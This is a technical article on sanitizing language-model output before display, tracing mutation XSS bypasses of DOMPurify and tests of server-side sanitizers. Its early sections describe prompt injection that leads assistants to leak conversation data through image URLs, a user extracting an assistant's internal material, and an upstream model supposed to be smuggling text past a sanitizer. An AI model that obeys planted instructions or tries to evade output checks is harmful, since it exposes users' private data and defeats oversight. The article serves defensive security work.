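# Attacks on the sanitizers between a language model and its user

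## What an output sanitizer does and how it can fail

An output sanitizer is software that checks, strips or rewrites a language model's output before the user's browser, terminal or app displays it. Chat assistants need one because their answers can contain headings, tables, links and images as well as plain text. The program that interprets the answer (the consumer) treats some of the model's characters as instructions to format text, fetch an image or, in the worst case, run a script. Web developers have long sanitized their human users' comments and posts for the same reason. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a security nonprofit's list of ten leading risks for language-model applications, extends the practice to models, and its first recommendation is to treat the model as any other user.

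### From the model's tokens to the browser's requests

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize a web page, and it answers with a short paragraph containing one bold word and a chart. The model produces tokens, which are chunks of text often a few characters long, and the application joins them into a string. That string is usually Markdown, a plain-text format that uses punctuation for formatting. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and an exclamation mark followed by a label in square brackets and an address in parentheses inserts an image.

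John Gruber developed Markdown in 2004 with Aaron Swartz, and his description of the syntax left many cases open. According to CommonMark, a project that wrote a stricter specification, the programs that read Markdown diverged considerably over the next ten years. Nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error, so a program that misreads a document gives no warning, and people often take a while to notice that two programs disagree. A disagreement that is a nuisance when someone moves a wiki page between sites becomes a security problem when one of the programs is a sanitizer, because it may let through text that the other program reads differently.

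Next, a converter turns the Markdown into HTML, the markup language of web pages. The bold word is now inside `strong` tags, and the chart has become an `img` tag containing the address. Markdown also lets a writer include raw HTML, which many converters leave unchanged. In *How Can I Safely Render User-Submitted Markdown Without Allowing Raw HTML?*, a thread on the CommonMark forum, a developer asks whether switching raw HTML off would be enough. Respondents say it would not, because an ordinary Markdown link can still hold a script in its address and the converter can still produce badly nested tags. They recommend running a dedicated HTML sanitizer after the converter, so that it works on the markup that will reach the page. One contributor to *Make CommonMark safe by default?* had once built the cleaning into a converter but later decided against it, partly because doing it right is "surprisingly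 hard".

Then the browser parses the HTML. MDN's *Populating the page* explains that the browser first splits the markup into HTML tokens (start tags, end tags, attribute names and values) and then assembles them into the page tree, in which each element sits beneath the element that contains it. The browser builds a tree for every input, even malformed markup, and the tree may differ from what the markup seems to describe. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the relevant part of the HTML standard, covers such cases as a bold element and an italic element that overlap when one should enclose the other.

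The browser starts fetching files while it is still parsing the page. When the main parser reaches an image, the browser requests the file and continues parsing. A separate preload scanner runs ahead of the main parser and can start the download sooner. The request for the chart can therefore leave the user's computer before the browser has laid out the chart on the screen.

Developers can put a check at any of these stages, and each position leaves different steps still to come.

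| Position of the check | What it works on | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the converter | The model's text as a string | Markdown conversion, then HTML parsing |
| Inside the converter | A tree of paragraphs, links and images | Writing the tree out as HTML, then HTML parsing |
| After the converter | HTML | HTML parsing |
| In the browser, before display | A page tree | Nothing, if the application inserts that same tree; a further parse, if it writes the tree out as text first |
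| At the moment of the request | The address that the browser is about to fetch | Whatever the server at that address does with the request |

The check in the last row doesn't change the text, so it supplements the sanitizer more than it acts as one. On the web, this check is usually a Content Security Policy (CSP), a browser-enforced list of the places from which a page may load scripts, images and other content. W3C's specification, *Content Security Policy Level 3*, describes CSP as a way to limit the damage from injected content and says that it does not replace careful validation and encoding.

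### Who the adversary is

In most published cases, the attacker is an outsider who does not take part in the chat and uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model will read. Microsoft (2025) describes a typical attack in an account of its own defences. A user asks the assistant to process an outside document, the application combines the document with the user's request, and the model mistakes a sentence in the document for a legitimate instruction. The sentence can come from a web page, an email, a shared file or the data that a tool returns, and it may be in white type on a white background. The user is the victim and may notice nothing unusual.

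The user of an assistant can also be its attacker. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports a security exercise against a customer's support assistant that refused every direct question about itself. When El Yadini asked for raw structured data instead of prose, the assistant returned internal material, including retrieved documents and the output of its own safety classifier. El Yadini concludes that a rule in the model's instructions acts on the question, and that only filtering the output prevents such leaks. A user can also attack other people. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker submits a prompt that makes the model return a script, which then runs in a victim's browser.

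The remaining possibility is that the upstream model, whose text the sanitizer receives, is itself trying to get something past the sanitizer. OWASP's advice to treat the model like any other user nearly covers this case. But its stated reason is that whoever writes the prompt can influence the output, and it does not suppose that a model has aims of its own.

How much a sanitizer has to withstand depends on who is attacking it. An outsider has to get a model to reproduce a particular string and often cannot see the output. A user sees each answer and can try again. An upstream model controls every character that the sanitizer receives, so a defence that relies on the model garbling the attacker's text does not protect against it.

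### What a bad answer can do

The older danger is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a web page to run their script. Browsers treat all the code on a page as a legitimate part of the site, as Chrome for Developers' *Content Security Policy* explains, so the attacker's script can access the user's session data and anything else the site's own scripts can. *Trusting AI Output?*, an article by the login software vendor Auth0, describes the chatbot version. A web page contains a request to include a "helpful" script, the model copies the script into its summary, and the application inserts the summary into its own page as live HTML.

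Leaking data requires only an image. To load an image, a browser sends the image's full address to a server, and servers commonly log these addresses, which can include extra text. The attacker plants an instruction telling the model to find something private, such as the earlier conversation, and to write an image whose address names the attacker's server and ends with the private text in encoded form. The converter makes an image tag, the browser requests the image, and the private text ends up in the attacker's log. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data out to an attacker. It works without a click, even if the image doesn't exist. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the same sequence. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way but usually needs a click, though OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent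 clicks a link* (2026) notes that software that previews links may make the request in the background.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on a security researcher's blog, documents an early case. Text on a web page, even just a user comment or an advertisement, was enough to make Microsoft's chatbot write such an image. Microsoft responded in May 2023 with a CSP that generally stopped images from loading, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts. The same researcher had reported the problem to OpenAI early that year, and OpenAI added its first countermeasure in December. The problem persisted, and by July 2026 the developer Simon Willison (2026) had tagged 45 blog posts with "exfiltration-attacks".

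Allowing only reputable domains gives limited protection because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at an approved domain and end at the attacker's. OpenAI's agents therefore check the exact address instead. They fetch it automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning. An address that existed before the conversation is much less likely to contain information from it.

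### Five kinds of sanitizer

A sanitizer that escapes an answer replaces characters that have a special meaning, such as the sign that opens an HTML tag, with codes that the browser displays as those same characters. A script then appears on the screen as text and does not run. If the developer escapes the whole answer, any formatting that depended on HTML tags is also lost. Escaping works only when it fits the place where the text will go. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) gives the example of text escaped for HTML and then placed in the attribute that holds the JavaScript for a button's click. A browser may decode the escaped characters before it passes them to the JavaScript interpreter, which undoes the protection. Escaping can also fail when the developer applies two correct escapes in the wrong order.

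Stripping and redacting remove the dangerous part and leave the rest. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes both in Google's assistant, Gemini. Its sanitizer does not render images with external addresses. If a summary contains a suspicious link, the user sees "suspicious link removed" instead of the link.

A rewriting sanitizer keeps the element but changes how it behaves. Google's Colab, a programming notebook with a built-in assistant, puts the address of a Google redirect page in front of links so that the user has to confirm before leaving. In tests by Embrace The Red, it did this only for links to domains outside Google. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes a similar change that Anthropic made in July 2023 to stop Claude from leaking data through images. The interface stopped loading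 Markdown images automatically and offered a "Show Image" button instead. Data could still leak if the user clicked the button.

Blocking withholds the whole answer or action. Gemini does this in some cases and shows a security notice in place of the response. OpenAI has a related mechanism that detects when an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm, or blocks the step and prompts the agent to try another way.

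The last kind of sanitizer is a corrector model, a language model that rewrites another model's answer before the user sees it. A corrector can deal with faults that no list of tags describes, such as false claims or dangerous advice, but it is less predictable than a fixed rule. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make the attack less likely to succeed. A rule that drops every external image can be deterministic if it recognizes every image. A corrector model is probabilistic, and it is also vulnerable to prompt injection because an attacker may have shaped the text it reads.

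### The safety condition

Apart from the corrector, most of these designs have the same skeleton. Let x be the text that arrives. The sanitizer runs its own parser P on x and gets a structure P(x), for instance a tree of elements. It removes or changes whatever is forbidden, which leaves a cleaned structure t, and writes t out as a new string y. The consumer then runs its parser C on y. What the user's machine acts on is C(y), so the condition for safety is:

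**C(y) contains nothing forbidden.**

The sanitizer has inspected P(x) and the cleaned structure t, but not the result of applying C to the written form of t. Its finding holds for that result only if the result is t itself or something else free of forbidden content.

This can fail through a parser differential, where P and C read the same string as different structures. The sanitizer may parse a stretch of text as a harmless comment while the browser parses part of it as an element. Using the browser's own parser as P removes this gap but does not guarantee the condition, because writing a tree out and parsing it again can change it. Anne van Kesteren (2021), an editor of web standards, notes that it is generally possible to build page trees that change in such a round trip, and that the HTML standard includes a warning about this. Mutation XSS exploits this property with markup that looks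 harmless when checked but changes meaning when a browser parses it again.

A filter that only accepts or blocks is simpler because it passes accepted x on unchanged, so y equals x. It still depends on P and C interpreting x the same way. An application with several consumers, such as a web page and an email preview, has to meet the condition for each one.

"Forbidden" also needs a definition that a program can test. This is fairly easy for scripts but hard for leaks, because a URL containing a stolen password can be as well formed as any other, and a parser can't detect that the characters are private. OpenAI's crawler test avoids this problem by checking where the URL came from.

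### Content that survives cleaning and content that cleaning creates

A toy filter can show both ways of breaking the condition. It is meant to keep the word "cat" out of a text by going through the text once and deleting "cat" wherever it occurs.

If the input is "c-at", the filter finds no "cat" and passes the text on, but a consumer that skips hyphens will read "cat". Here the forbidden word was already in the input, in a spelling the filter did not recognize. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a 2025 attack of the same name on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which got past a link filter in this way by using a second syntax for Markdown links.

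A filter that deletes "cat" can also create the word by deleting it. Given "cacatt", the filter deletes the "cat" in the middle, which joins "ca" to "t" and leaves "cat" in the output. This failure doesn't depend on any quirk in the consumer. With two rules, the input doesn't even need to contain "cat". A filter that first deletes every "cat" and then every "dog" finds no "cat" in "cadogt", deletes "dog", and outputs "cat".

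Real software has had this fault often enough that MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for it, *CWE-182*, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value". Its examples include an XSS filter that strips a script tag nested inside another script tag, and several web servers that removed pieces of a file path and so produced a path they were supposed to block.

Creation and survival need different repairs. The toy filter can prevent creation by repeating its deletions until a full pass finds nothing to delete. This process must end because each deletion shortens the text by three letters, and the final text cannot contain the word. The filter can also leave a marker in place of the word, so that the text on either side never joins, or reject the text outright. None of this helps with "c-at", which does not contain "cat" no matter how many times the filter runs. To prevent survival, the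 filter has to interpret the text as the consumer will, or allow only a narrow set of forms whose interpretation is not in doubt. MITRE recommends the second approach, an "accept known good" rule, and advises developers to decode input and convert it to a canonical form, the single permitted way of writing it, before they check it. It also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can bring back dangerous text after the check has passed.

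## Browser repairs that undo HTML sanitizing, 2007 to 2026

Developers wrote the first HTML sanitizers for webmail, forums and blogs, and attackers were bypassing them long before chat assistants existed. One method, mutation XSS, exploits the repairs that browsers make to broken markup while parsing it, and attackers have kept finding new ways to use it for almost twenty years. A chat application is exposed to the same attack if it sanitizes the HTML made from a model's answer and then passes the cleaned string to the browser.

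### Why a second parse can give a different tree

Browsers display badly written pages as well as they can. If an author forgets to close a paragraph, the browser closes it. Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, gives three reasons for this: visitors shouldn't lose a page over a small mistake, many people who write HTML have little training, and old pages have to keep working in new browsers.

Some repairs move elements. *Bypassing Your Defense*, a tutorial on the subject, gives the example of a heading placed directly inside a table, where HTML doesn't allow one. The browser moves the heading in front of the table and leaves the table empty. The HTML standard prescribes repairs like this in detail, although Sonar notes that the major browsers still differ in places.

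A sanitizer that uses the browser's own parser inspects the tree after the parser has repaired it, so a single round of repairs would not undo the sanitizing. But sanitizers usually return a string, which the browser parses and repairs a second time.

Bentkowski (2020), in *Mutation XSS via namespace confusion*, shows how the second parse can change the tree, using a harmless fragment from the HTML standard:

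`<form id="outer"><div></form><form id="inner"><input>`

HTML forbids a form inside another form. To enforce this, the parser keeps a record of the form that is currently open, and it ignores any new opening form tag while that record is set. A closing form tag always clears the record. The first parse goes as follows:

1. The parser creates the outer form and records it as open.
2. It creates the `div`, a plain container, inside that form.
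3. It reaches the closing form tag and clears the record. The `div` is still open, though, so whatever comes next will go into the `div` and therefore into the outer form.
4. It reaches the second opening form tag. The record is empty, so it creates the inner form inside the `div` and puts the input field in it.

The result is a form inside a form, which the rule was meant to prevent. Written out as text, the tree looks like this:

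`<form id="outer"><div><form id="inner"><input></form></div></form>`

Every tag now closes in the right order, unlike in the original. But when the browser parses this version, the outer form is still open when it reaches the second opening form tag. The browser ignores that tag, so the inner form disappears and the input field ends up directly in the `div`.

This change is harmless, except that whatever the user types now belongs to the wrong form. But the sanitizer inspected a tree with two forms, and the page contains only one. In terms of the safety condition, C(y) differs from t even though P and C are the same parser. Every browser that follows the standard will do the same, so this isn't a bug in any one browser.

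### From a print preview bug to mutation XSS

The first published attack of this kind depended on a bug in one browser. In 2006 a user complained that print preview was damaging pages, and in 2007 the researcher Yosuke Hasegawa traced the problem to `innerHTML`, a property that scripts use to read an element's contents as a string or replace them. When a script reads `innerHTML`, the browser writes out its parsed tree of those contents as HTML. When a script assigns a string to it, the browser parses that string. Internet Explorer often dropped the quotation marks around an attribute's value when it wrote out a tree, and it also accepted backticks as quotation marks. A value that began with backticks could therefore lose its quotation marks, and at the next parse the rest of the value could become a new attribute that ran a script.

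In 2013 Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues showed in *mXSS Attacks* that this flaw, which had looked isolated and easy to correct, was the first member of a class, which they named mutation XSS. They described seven subclasses, six of them new, and found that the class affected all three major browser families of the time, Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome. The browsers simplified a tree as they wrote it out, mostly to save processing time. Several of the new attacks exploited the way browsers handled escaped characters in style rules, where an escaped quotation mark came back as a real one and ended the surrounding text early. In most of the subclasses, each read of `innerHTML` could remove another layer of escaping.

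Heiderich and colleagues tested webmail services because these have to display HTML written by strangers. Almost all of them were vulnerable, including Hotmail, Yahoo! Mail and Roundcube. In most of them, the script ran when the user clicked "Reply", because they used `innerHTML` to copy the message into the editor. Opening the email did not run the script, because they displayed messages without `innerHTML`. The researchers also tested sanitizer libraries, including HTML Purifier, OWASP AntiSamy, jSoup and kses, and all of them let the attacks through. About a third of the 10,000 most popular websites used `innerHTML` in a way that could trigger a mutation, but it is less clear how many were open to attack, because a site is only at risk if the text it handles this way comes from an outsider.

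Sanitizer developers could not solve this by tightening their rules, because the text was harmless when it left the server and a rule strict enough to catch it would also have broken many legitimate pages. A complete defence on the server would have had to simulate the mutations of all three browser families.

The paper proposed that servers replace fragile markup with equivalent markup that browsers wrote out correctly. Adding a space to the end of an attribute's value, for example, makes the browser keep the quotation marks and rarely changes the meaning. The team built such measures into HTML Purifier, which co-author Edward Yang had written. These measures worked only for a limited subset of HTML. Style rules were harder to handle because even escaped special characters were unsafe in them.

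The team wrote TrueHTML, an 820-byte browser script that passed the DOM tree to the browser's XML writer whenever a page read `innerHTML`. The XML writer did not introduce the mutations. Across 5,000 web addresses, the script increased loading time by 31% on average, but the researchers could not separate out network delays. In local tests, an email body took 349 milliseconds to load with the script and 316 without it, while a Facebook profile loaded slightly faster with it. The team put most of its effort into alerting browser makers, several of whom changed their software in response.

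Fixing browser bugs one at a time could not fully solve the problem, because even a browser with no bugs removes a level of nesting from the nested form. In 2013, nobody had yet published an attack that exploited this kind of standard-conforming change.

### One style element, parsed in two ways

Cure53, the security firm of the paper's lead author, Mario Heiderich, started the sanitizer library DOMPurify in February 2014. DOMPurify runs in the browser and uses the browser's own parser, which is its great advantage. Sanitizers that bring their own parser can go wrong before any round trip. Sonar found this problem in Joplin, a note-taking program whose sanitizer used a parser built for speed over accuracy. The flaw let a malicious note run commands on the user's computer.

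DOMPurify avoids that kind of parser differential, but by default it returns a string, which the browser must parse again. According to Cure53's report on a February 2015 security test, this let an attacker bypass the library in Internet Explorer 9, which still had one of the mutations from the 2013 paper. The maintainers then stopped supporting that browser.

The more serious bypasses came from DOMPurify's default of accepting SVG, a markup language for drawings, and MathML, one for formulas, as well as ordinary HTML. All three can appear on the same page, and the parser assigns each element to one of them, called the element's namespace. The namespace affects how the parser treats what comes next.

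The `style` element, which holds rules for a page's appearance, is parsed differently in HTML than in SVG or MathML. In HTML, the parser treats everything inside it as plain text until it reaches a closing style tag, but in SVG or MathML, `style` can contain other elements with their own attributes. If the value of one of those attributes includes a closing style tag followed by more markup, the whole value is inert text in SVG or MathML. When the same characters are parsed as HTML, the parser doesn't recognize the attribute, so the closing tag ends the `style` element and the markup after it becomes part of the page.

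To get past the sanitizer, an attacker therefore needs the same `style` element to be in one namespace during the check and another on the page. Browser repairs can move elements between namespaces, and the researchers who bypassed DOMPurify in 2019 and 2020 looked for repairs that did this.

### Bentkowski's bypasses and the namespace check

Michał Bentkowski, then a penetration tester at the security company Securitum, found the first of these in September 2019. According to Securitum's write-up, it began with a closing paragraph tag inside an SVG drawing, with no opening tag before it. Chrome and Safari repaired this by creating an empty paragraph inside the drawing. DOMPurify inspected the tree, found only permitted elements and wrote it out with both an opening and a closing paragraph tag. SVG doesn't allow an opening paragraph tag, and the browsers repaired this differently, by closing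 the drawing and moving the paragraph and everything after it outside. A `style` element that DOMPurify had checked as SVG ended up on the page as HTML.

Cure53 added a check for this in version 2.0.1 and released it the day before the write-up appeared. Securitum advised anyone who couldn't update to forbid SVG and MathML. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, also received a report of Bentkowski's discovery as a parser bug. According to *Bypassing Your Defense*, they found that the browser had been following the HTML standard and that the fault was in the standard. The standard's editors added a rule for the stray closing tag, and Chromium adopted it.

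A year later Bentkowski found a use for the nested forms. He had long suspected that they could defeat a sanitizer, but a form that disappears does no damage by itself, so he combined them with an odd rule in MathML. The parser normally treats anything inside certain MathML text elements as HTML. Two rare elements are exceptions, and stay in MathML if they sit directly inside the text element but count as HTML if anything comes between. Bentkowski put the inner form between the text element and one of these rare elements. During DOMPurify's check the rare element was therefore HTML, and so was the `style` element inside it, whose contents were plain text. On the second parse the inner form vanished, leaving the rare element directly inside the text element. The rare element became MathML, and the browser parsed the contents of the `style` element as markup.

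Cure53 released a fix on September 18, 2020, and Fastmail, an email provider that uses DOMPurify, paid Bentkowski a $250 reward, The Daily Swig reported. Within days another researcher found a new bypass with the same root cause, using a table instead of the forms. As with the misplaced heading, the browser moved the rare element in front of the table, but only after assigning it a namespace. The second parse began with the element in its new position and assigned it a different namespace.

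Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the web security company PortSwigger, then bypassed Cure53's patch, which searched for suspicious markup in a tree's text but not in its comments. *Bypassing DOMPurify again with mutation XSS* describes how Heyes hid the markup in a comment, first for Chrome and then for Firefox. Cure53 closed this gap in version 2.1, though the mutation remained in both browsers. In *From SVG and back, yet another mutation XSS via namespace confusion*, Santos built on Bentkowski's work to create another bypass, which affected versions before 2.2.2.

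By December Bentkowski had decided to contribute a repair instead of another attack. According to Securitum's account of the repair, each of the bypasses needed an element in a namespace where correctly written markup would never put it, such as an HTML paragraph directly inside a drawing. DOMPurify had been checking an element's name but not whether that name belonged in the namespace.

DOMPurify's new check accepts an element in SVG only if the SVG specification defines it, applies the same test to MathML, and rejects elements in HTML that belong only to SVG or MathML. It also checks every change of namespace from parent to child. For example, HTML may change to SVG only at an `svg` element, and SVG may change back to HTML only inside the few elements that allow it. DOMPurify deletes any element that breaks these rules.

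The namespace check was a better kind of fix than the earlier ones because it rejects a misplaced element whatever the attacker has hidden inside it and whichever repair put it there. The 2020 patch had looked for signs of an attack in the text, so Heyes could put them elsewhere.

### The nesting bypasses of 2024

DOMPurify had further trouble after these repairs, although *Bypassing Your Defense* says it had essentially none. In 2024 a researcher using the name icesfont found a bypass based on very deep nesting. Browsers limit how deeply they will nest elements and flatten whatever goes deeper, so a tree near the limit can change shape when the browser parses it again.

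DOMPurify 3.1.1 responded by counting nesting levels and allowing no more than 255. The vulnerability seems to be new, and researchers may find variations, according to the release notes for that version. Debian's *CVE-2024-45801*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, records that other nesting techniques could get past the depth check. An attacker could also weaken the check through prototype pollution, in which a flaw elsewhere in a page's code lets someone change the default properties that all JavaScript objects share. Version 3.1.3 fixed both problems. OSV's *CVE-2024-47875* (2024), from a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, rates the nesting-based mutation XSS 10.0 for severity, the highest possible score.

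The namespace check had worked as intended, but it covered only one reason why a tree might change.

### Editing or moving markup after cleaning

An application can undo sanitizing by editing the markup afterward, which Sonar calls "desanitization". Its example is an application that renames every `svg` element to `custom-svg`, perhaps to keep drawings from interfering with the rest of the page. Browsers don't recognize the new name, so they treat everything inside the element as HTML instead of as a drawing. A `style` element that was harmless in the drawing may then release markup hidden in it. Sonar reports finding such vulnerabilities in the customer-support system osTicket and in three encrypted email services, Proton Mail, Tutanota and Skiff. In Tutanota's desktop program, the flaw let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

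Desanitization is a creation failure, like the filter that produces "cat" by deleting "dog". Here the application's programmer adds the deletion or replacement, and may not know that it affects security. The documentation for Cure53's *DOMPurify* library warns that changing HTML after sanitizing it, or passing it to another library that might alter it, can easily "void the effects of sanitization".

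An application can cause the same problem by putting the cleaned text somewhere unexpected, even if it doesn't change the text. OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) describes a case that researchers at the security company Fluid Attacks reported in DOMPurify 3.3.1. Their test application cleaned some text, then wrapped it in another element before assigning it to the page. Six of the ten wrappers they tried were unsafe, including `noscript` and `iframe`, because the browser can treat their contents as plain text up to the closing tag. If an attribute in the cleaned text contained that closing tag, the wrapper ended early and the rest of the attribute's value became live markup. The other four wrappers, `div`, `textarea`, `title` and `style`, were safe.

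According to OSV's entry, the application is at fault for changing the context after cleaning, but Cure53 changed the library anyway. DOMPurify already searched attribute values for some of these closing tags, which explains why the attack failed in some of the wrappers. Its list lacked `textarea` until version 3.2.7, and five more elements were still missing in 3.3.1, according to *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Version 3.3.2 added them. No sanitizer can prepare a string for every place where an application might put it. Removing every conceivable closing tag helps with wrappers, but it does not help when an application renames elements.

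### What the 2026 advisories were about

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* lists 21 security advisories for DOMPurify in 2026, an unusually high number for one year. The total is a poor measure of mutation XSS, because only three of the advisories concern a cleaned string that the browser parses again inside a different element.

Most of the other advisories require an option that many applications never switch on. Seven mention DOMPurify's in-place mode in their titles. In this mode, DOMPurify cleans a tree that the application has already built, rather than a string. An attacker who influenced how that tree was built can leave something in it that makes the cleaning fail. In one case, a script element could return a false name, so DOMPurify treated it as permitted. Other advisories involve hooks, which are functions that a developer adds to the cleaning process. If a hook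 removed an element partway through, DOMPurify could miss the event handlers inside it (pieces of script that run when, say, an image fails to load), and they could still run afterwards.

Several of these flaws remained because earlier fixes were incomplete. Version 3.4.16 handled hooks that removed the element being processed, but not hooks that removed its parent or a neighbour. New browser features also made further fixes necessary. According to release notes collected in *Compare Versions*, DOMPurify 3.4.4 opened a bypass by allowing a recently introduced HTML element, and users should install the fix immediately.

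According to notes from April 2026 reproduced in NewReleases' *npm dompurify 3.4.1*, the maintainers also strengthened their fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The tests specify what must never appear in the output and include a deliberate failure to check that they can detect one.

### Is a sanitized string unsafe by design?

After his 2020 bypass, Bentkowski wrote that assigning DOMPurify's output string to `innerHTML` is "prone to mutation XSS-es by design", and that more cases were only a matter of time. He recommended having the library return the cleaned tree, which an application can insert directly without parsing the HTML a second time.

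This was a good forecast. The next bypass came days later, and the one with the maximum severity score came in less than four years. The reasoning behind it is also sound. Cure53 can identify and reject kinds of trees that change in the round trip, as it has for misplaced namespaces and deep nesting, but it has no proof that its list of them is complete.

Not every page using the pattern is open to attack, though. Snyk's *dompurify*, a security company's page on the library, listed 44 known vulnerabilities in November 2026, none of which affected the latest version, 3.4.17. The recent mutation advisories are also narrower than the old ones. In 2019 and 2020, an application could use DOMPurify as intended and still run the attacker's script. In Fluid Attacks' test, the attack worked only if the application put the string into an unusual wrapper, and it failed with the plain `div` from Bentkowski's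 example.

DOMPurify has a good record of repair, but a release can still be vulnerable until the next repair. Version 3.4.16 was the latest release from September 23 to October 12, 2026, and Snyk now lists six vulnerabilities in it, two of them critical. Snyk counts about 80 million DOMPurify downloads a week, and the applications that include it don't all update on the day of a release.

Returning a tree also has drawbacks. Sonar, which also recommends it, says that it works only if the sanitizer runs in the user's browser, and that the content may look different because the browser has not adapted it to its surroundings. An application that cleans text on a server has to send a string. Cure53 supports sanitizing on a server but warns that the result depends on the program standing in for the browser's parser, and some of these programs have known holes. In 2024, researchers tested several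 server-side sanitizers against real browsers. Tree output has also had bugs. DOMPurify has an option to remove expressions that some page-building frameworks would execute, but in 2026 researchers found that some of these expressions survived when the library returned a tree, although the string output was clean.

That bug and the in-place ones are still a weaker objection to Bentkowski's advice than they may appear, because they are mistakes in DOMPurify's code that Cure53 can fix permanently. No change to the library can remove the round trip, which is a property of HTML, so an application that runs in the browser and can insert a tree has good reason to do so.

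Where a string is unavoidable, the simplest precaution is to allow fewer kinds of markup. DOMPurify has a setting that accepts only HTML, and the bypasses of 2019 and 2020 all needed SVG or MathML. Most chat answers would lose little under this setting, although an assistant that displays mathematics may need MathML for its formulas. Sonar also suggests deleting or encoding anything that the parser would treat as raw text, which removes a common place to hide malicious markup but can break style rules.

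Browser makers have made the round trip less dangerous. Chrome now encodes angle brackets in attribute values when it converts a tree back to HTML, so a closing tag hidden in an attribute no longer becomes a real tag when the HTML is parsed again. This would have stopped the 2019 attack but not Bentkowski's 2020 attack, which kept its markup in the text of a `style` element. It also doesn't help when a server writes the HTML, as in Fluid Attacks' demonstration. Several browsers also ship a built-in sanitizer inspired by DOMPurify.

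## Testing server-side sanitizers against browsers

A chat service that sanitizes a model's answer on its own server cannot use the parser in the user's browser, so its sanitizer may interpret markup differently from the browser (a parser differential). In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), Klein and Johns tested 11 popular sanitizers written for JavaScript, .NET, PHP, Ruby and Java. All 11 misread some markup, and they bypassed nine.

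### Twelve million fragments

Klein and Johns began by searching the HTML standard for elements with awkward parsing rules. They collected 47, including elements that must not be nested, belong only inside a table, or switch the parser to SVG or MathML.

The generator, MutaGen, starts with a simple piece of markup that runs a script, such as an image tag with code to run if the image fails to load. It then applies up to 25 random changes, such as putting an opening tag in front, escaping some characters, or enclosing everything so far in an attribute's value. Any sanitizer should recognize the starting markup, so a bypass usually indicates a parsing mistake rather than a gap in a list of forbidden tags.

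The researchers generated 12 million different fragments and ran each one through every sanitizer. They used the default settings and, where a sanitizer allowed it, relaxed settings that permitted all the tags and attributes in the test. The script in each fragment called a reporting function. If that call was still in the sanitizer's output, they loaded the output in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. They loaded it twice in each browser, once as a whole document and once through `innerHTML`, because browsers parse the two differently. They also loaded all the fragments without sanitizing them. The run took two weeks on a 64-core server.

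To see where a sanitizer had gone wrong, they modified its code or used its hooks to extract the tree it had built, and compared that tree with the browser's. They listed the path from the top of each tree to every item at the end of a branch, then divided the number of paths the two trees shared by the number of different paths in both together:

**similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|**

Identical trees score 1. Two trees with three paths each, two of them shared, have four different paths between them and score 0.5.

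| Sanitizer | Written for | Similarity to Chromium's tree | Bypass found |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | Ruby | 0.94 | Relaxed settings only |
| HtmlSanitizer | .NET | 0.90 | Relaxed settings only |
| DOMPurify, run on a server | JavaScript | 0.87 to 0.88 | Default settings, with an older parser |
| AntiSamy | Java | 0.58 | Default settings |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | PHP | 0.52 | Default settings |
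| jSoup | Java | 0.51 | Relaxed settings only |
| google-caja-sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.50 | Default settings |
| sanitize-html | JavaScript | 0.39 | None |
| sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.36 | Default settings |
| loofah | Ruby | 0.22 | None |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | .NET | 0.15 | Default settings |

The relaxed settings were extremely permissive, but most of the bypasses that depended on them needed only one or two extra tags to be allowed. Websites do change which tags they allow. For example, AntiSamy comes with a configuration modelled on eBay's that allows `noscript`, one of the most troublesome elements in the study.

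The two sanitizers that were not bypassed, sanitize-html and loofah, were among the worst at parsing HTML as the browser does, while the most accurate one, rgrove/sanitize, had a bypass. Both sanitize-html and loofah escaped text when they wrote out the parsed tree, and they left escapes already in the input intact. If such a sanitizer misparses a tag as text, it writes the tag out in escaped form, so the browser also displays it as text. Klein and Johns estimate that escaping all text and attribute values would have stopped 14 of the 16 bypasses they list.

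A sanitizer with a poor parser deletes or rearranges harmless content, and every sanitizer in the study did some of this. Klein and Johns conclude that a server-side sanitizer cannot be both accurate and secure. Their results support this for accuracy but are less discouraging about security alone, since two widely used libraries withstood the whole test.

### Direct bypass and coercion

Klein and Johns distinguish two ways to exploit a sanitizer's parser. In a direct bypass, the sanitizer lets harmful input through. In the other, the attacker gets the sanitizer to turn input that is harmless in a browser into something harmful. The first is the survival failure of the toy "cat" filter and the second is its creation failure, and both occur in real libraries.

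An `iframe` inside a drop-down list directly bypassed the two sanitizers based on Caja, an abandoned Google project. HTML parsers normally treat the contents of an `iframe` as plain text, and so did these sanitizers. But they missed the rule that a drop-down list may not contain an `iframe`. The browser followed that rule, so it dropped the tag and parsed the supposed text as markup.

Another direct bypass used CDATA sections, which mark text as literal in XML. Browsers treat a CDATA section in ordinary HTML as a comment that ends at the first closing angle bracket, but Typo3's sanitizer expected it to continue to its proper end. Browsers therefore parsed the text between those two points as markup, while the sanitizer treated it as part of the comment. Klein's slides for a talk on the study, *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, report the same flaw in HotCRP, a website that runs peer review for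 several leading security conferences. Klein tried it on a test conference. Conferences on the site shared login data, so an attacker's script could have collected reviewers' passwords.

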